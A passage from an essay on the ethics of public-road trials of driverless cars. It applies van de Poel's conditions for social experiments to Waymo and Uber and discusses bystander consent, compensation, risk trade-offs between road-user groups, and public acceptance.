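| 7. No damage to society's resilience | During San Francisco's power cut, stalled Waymo cars blocked streets and made the emergency worse. |
| 8. Reasonable hope of social benefit | Waymo can point to its injury record. A newcomer has only a forecast. |
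| 9. Clear responsibilities | In Arizona, neither state nor federal officials checked Uber's test. |
| 10. Informed subjects | People may recognise a test car, but they can't find out which faults its developer knows about. |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | California reviews each company. Arizona's elected governor allowed testing in general, without any review of Uber's plans. |
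| 12. Influence for the people exposed | Californians could comment on the state's rules. In Austin, the school district could ask Waymo to keep its cars away at school times. |
| 13. A right to withdraw | Bystanders can withdraw only by staying off the road. |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable people | Waymo reviews how its cars behave around pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software didn't expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. |
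| 15. Fair sharing of risks and benefits | The company and its passengers benefit first. People on foot share the risk from the start. |
| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | Nobody can reverse a death. Families can sue, but may have to prove who was at fault. |

van de Poel regards the conditions as obligations that a strong enough reason can override, so failing one does not automatically rule out a test. He also asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because weighing benefits against risks requires knowledge that people lack about a new technology. That is the knowledge the RAND model has to assume.

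Bystanders' inability to withdraw from a trial should count for more than failing just one of van de Poel's sixteen conditions. He replaces individual consent with approval by a public body, which could allow a majority to sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit. To prevent that, he includes the right to withdraw, along with influence over the trial, protection for vulnerable people, fair sharing of risks and benefits, and compensation for harm. If bystanders cannot withdraw, the other safeguards have to be stronger.

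Compensation is probably the easiest of these to improve. Koopman and Widen want injured people to be able to sue under ordinary negligence law, which they expect to be quicker and cheaper than proving a product defective. But some legal systems reduce or refuse payment to a victim who was partly to blame, as a jaywalker might be. A state could instead require companies to compensate any bystander their test cars injure, whoever was at fault. The company, which chose to run the test, would then bear the cost.

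### Whether a lower average can excuse a higher risk for some

Koopman argues that lowering the total number of road deaths is not enough. He imagines, without expecting it to happen, that every car in the United States becomes automated tomorrow and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights.

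In his view, automated cars should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users, such as pedestrians, children or construction workers. A fleet that did so would be unacceptable to him, however good its average safety. A 2020 report for the European Commission likewise recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before. Koopman and Widen apply the same concern to road tests.

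The obvious objection is that such a rule can lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting that car would save the 100 pedestrians but let the 1,000 occupants die. Most people both ride in cars and walk, and someone who didn't know which they would be doing on the day of a crash would probably choose the car that kills fewer people overall.

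This reply works less well for people who are nearly always on foot. In a hypothetical town, cars kill ten occupants and two pedestrians a year, and a switch to automated cars changes that to four of each. Total deaths fall by a third and residents who often ride in cars are safer, but those who never do face twice the risk. People who can't afford a car or a robotaxi are more likely to be in the second group.

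Companies can often avoid trading one group's safety for another's by improving the design. Uber's limits on braking protected drivers behind its cars but increased the risk to people in front. Correcting the cars' prediction faults, as Uber did after the crash, could protect pedestrians without harder braking. Before accepting a trade between groups, a regulator could ask the company to show that no reasonable change would protect both.

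Waymo's record doesn't show such a trade so far, because its rate of injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists is also well below that of human drivers. A new company would find it hard to prove the same. By Waymo's comparison, human drivers have an injury crash with a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. A fleet would need to drive almost 9 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse, and many more to show the same for children alone. Regulators can't demand that evidence before a trial starts, but they can require tests with child-sized dummies on a closed course and set in advance the level of harm that would stop the trial.

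### What the public will accept

Public opinion matters if elected officials are to approve tests on people's behalf, though a favourable poll would not amount to consent. A 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Koopman and Widen, found that people might tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that the cars would have to be about a hundred times as safe for the risk to be broadly acceptable. Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as its human benchmark, measured by injury crashes per mile, which is just above the first level and far below the second. The study came out before most people had seen a driverless car, so those who now share streets with them may judge differently.

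Koopman doubts that familiarity and education will remove the public's remaining fear. He thinks people have good reason to care about incidents such as cars passing stopped school buses, even when nobody gets hurt. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay away at school times although no child had been hurt. Other opponents may have different motives, such as California's Teamsters, who threatened to sue over the state's 2026 rules and also have drivers' jobs to protect.

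Some critics have asked for conditions rather than a ban. Policy@Manchester's *A future for autonomous vehicles in the UK* (2024) describes a coalition that wanted robotaxi operators in San Francisco and elsewhere in California to meet standard performance milestones before each expansion. The approval process did not require this. The companies also withheld some operating data, citing commercial confidentiality, so residents who might have accepted the tests based on that data could not judge it.

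To learn what bystanders think of robotaxi tests, researchers would have to ask about a particular test, including its speed, its hours and whether anyone is in the driver's seat. Surveys of whether people would ride in a robotaxi don't measure this. A person may be afraid to ride in one but not mind walking past it, or may enjoy the rides and still object to a trial outside a school.
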